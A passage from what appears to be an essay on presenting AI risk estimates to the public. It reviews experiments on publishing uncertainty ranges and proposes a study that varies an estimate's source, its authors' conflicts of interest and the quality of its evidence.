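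A company could gain trust in the same way by publishing a best estimate of 0.05% with a range of 0.04% to 0.06%, even if it had invented all three numbers. Published ranges can be too narrow, as in the Reactor Safety Study, whose error bounds outside reviewers found "greatly understated". The experiments support publishing a range, but an independent reviewer still has to check that it is wide enough.

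Neither van der Bles and colleagues nor Kerr and colleagues varied who had produced the figure, whether that source had money at stake or whether other experts disagreed, all of which matter for AI. Their participants also read one short text and answered straight away, whereas the public will hear conflicting claims about AI for years.

An experiment on AI risk could show readers the same estimate but randomly attribute it to a company, a government institute or an international panel. It could tell some readers that the estimate's authors own shares in the developer, show others a dissenting expert's view, and give readers a revised figure a month later. It should also vary the quality of the evidence, for example by showing half the readers an estimate based on a survey of 16 of the company's staff and the other half one based on repeated tests by outsiders. The best way to present estimates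 would be the one that made readers trust the test-based estimate much more than the survey-based one, even if it lowered their average trust in the two.
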